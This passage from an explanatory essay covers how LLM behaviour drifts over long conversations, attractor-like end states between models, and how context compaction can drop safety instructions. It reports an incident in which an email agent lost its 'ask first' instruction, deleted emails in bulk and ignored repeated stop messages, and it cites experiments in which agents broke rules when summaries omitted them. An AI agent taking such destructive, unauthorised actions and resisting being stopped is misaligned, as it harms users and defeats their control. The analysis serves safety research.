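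In the customer task, reminders of the original goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average divergence modestly, by 6% to 12%. Ratings by another AI model improved more, from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. Dongre and colleagues say that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium, but their own estimate of it for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. They did not test any safety-critical behaviour.

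If a model's behaviour drifts and then settles, that is reassuring only if the behaviour it settles into is acceptable. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied where conversations end up when two AI models debate a controversial topic for 20 turns. When both sides were copies of the same model, the debates started out alike but moved towards a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku, for instance, often commented on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping call these end states attractor-like because an attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. Repeating some of the debates led to similar end states.

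In 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols with very few words. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and testing only the first few turns would not have revealed it.

The two studies are compatible, since both describe conversations that settle. But Dongre and colleagues measured the distance from one reference model, while Ko and Geiping found that the end state depends on which models are talking. When different models debated, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end state, compared with about a quarter for Claude Haiku. Most of these end states involve style rather than harm. Neither study ran the most relevant test for safety, which would be to push a model into harmful behaviour, remove the pressure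 and see whether it returned to its earlier behaviour.

### When shortening the context removes an instruction

Removing context can cause a flip as well as undo one. During long tasks, an AI agent's context fills up, so the software running the agent periodically replaces it with a summary, a process developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out a safety instruction, the evidence that instruction provided against a harmful action disappears in a single step. Suppose L is −3, and an instruction to ask before acting contributes −4 to that total. Losing the instruction raises L to 1 and the probability of the action from 5% to 73%. The trend in L before compaction would not predict this jump.

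This seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She had asked an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents on one's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she said she had told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk and kept going despite several messages telling it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

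Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but not whether Yue got the emails back. They may have been recoverable, because one of the agent's commands was to "trash" old messages, and many email services let people restore messages from the trash. The case is good evidence that an agent can lose an instruction and do damage, but not that the damage was irreversible. The explanation that the agent lost the instruction is Yue's own, and nobody has published a test that reruns the task with the instruction kept.

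Controlled experiments support her explanation. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) gave agents legitimate tasks and a chance to do something unauthorised. The agents never broke the rules when they had the full context or a summary that kept the rules, but they broke them 87% of the time when the summary left the rules out. The missing rules therefore caused the failures, not the shortening itself.

Summaries seem especially likely to lose this kind of information. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover other information by rereading its files, but many of these instructions exist only in the conversation.

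*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from the gradual weakening of instructions as a conversation grows, which other researchers attribute to the model's attention spreading over more text. An operator could in principle detect gradual weakening in the log-odds and remind the model of its instructions. With compaction, the operator knows exactly when the risk arises and can copy the safety instructions word for word into every new summary.
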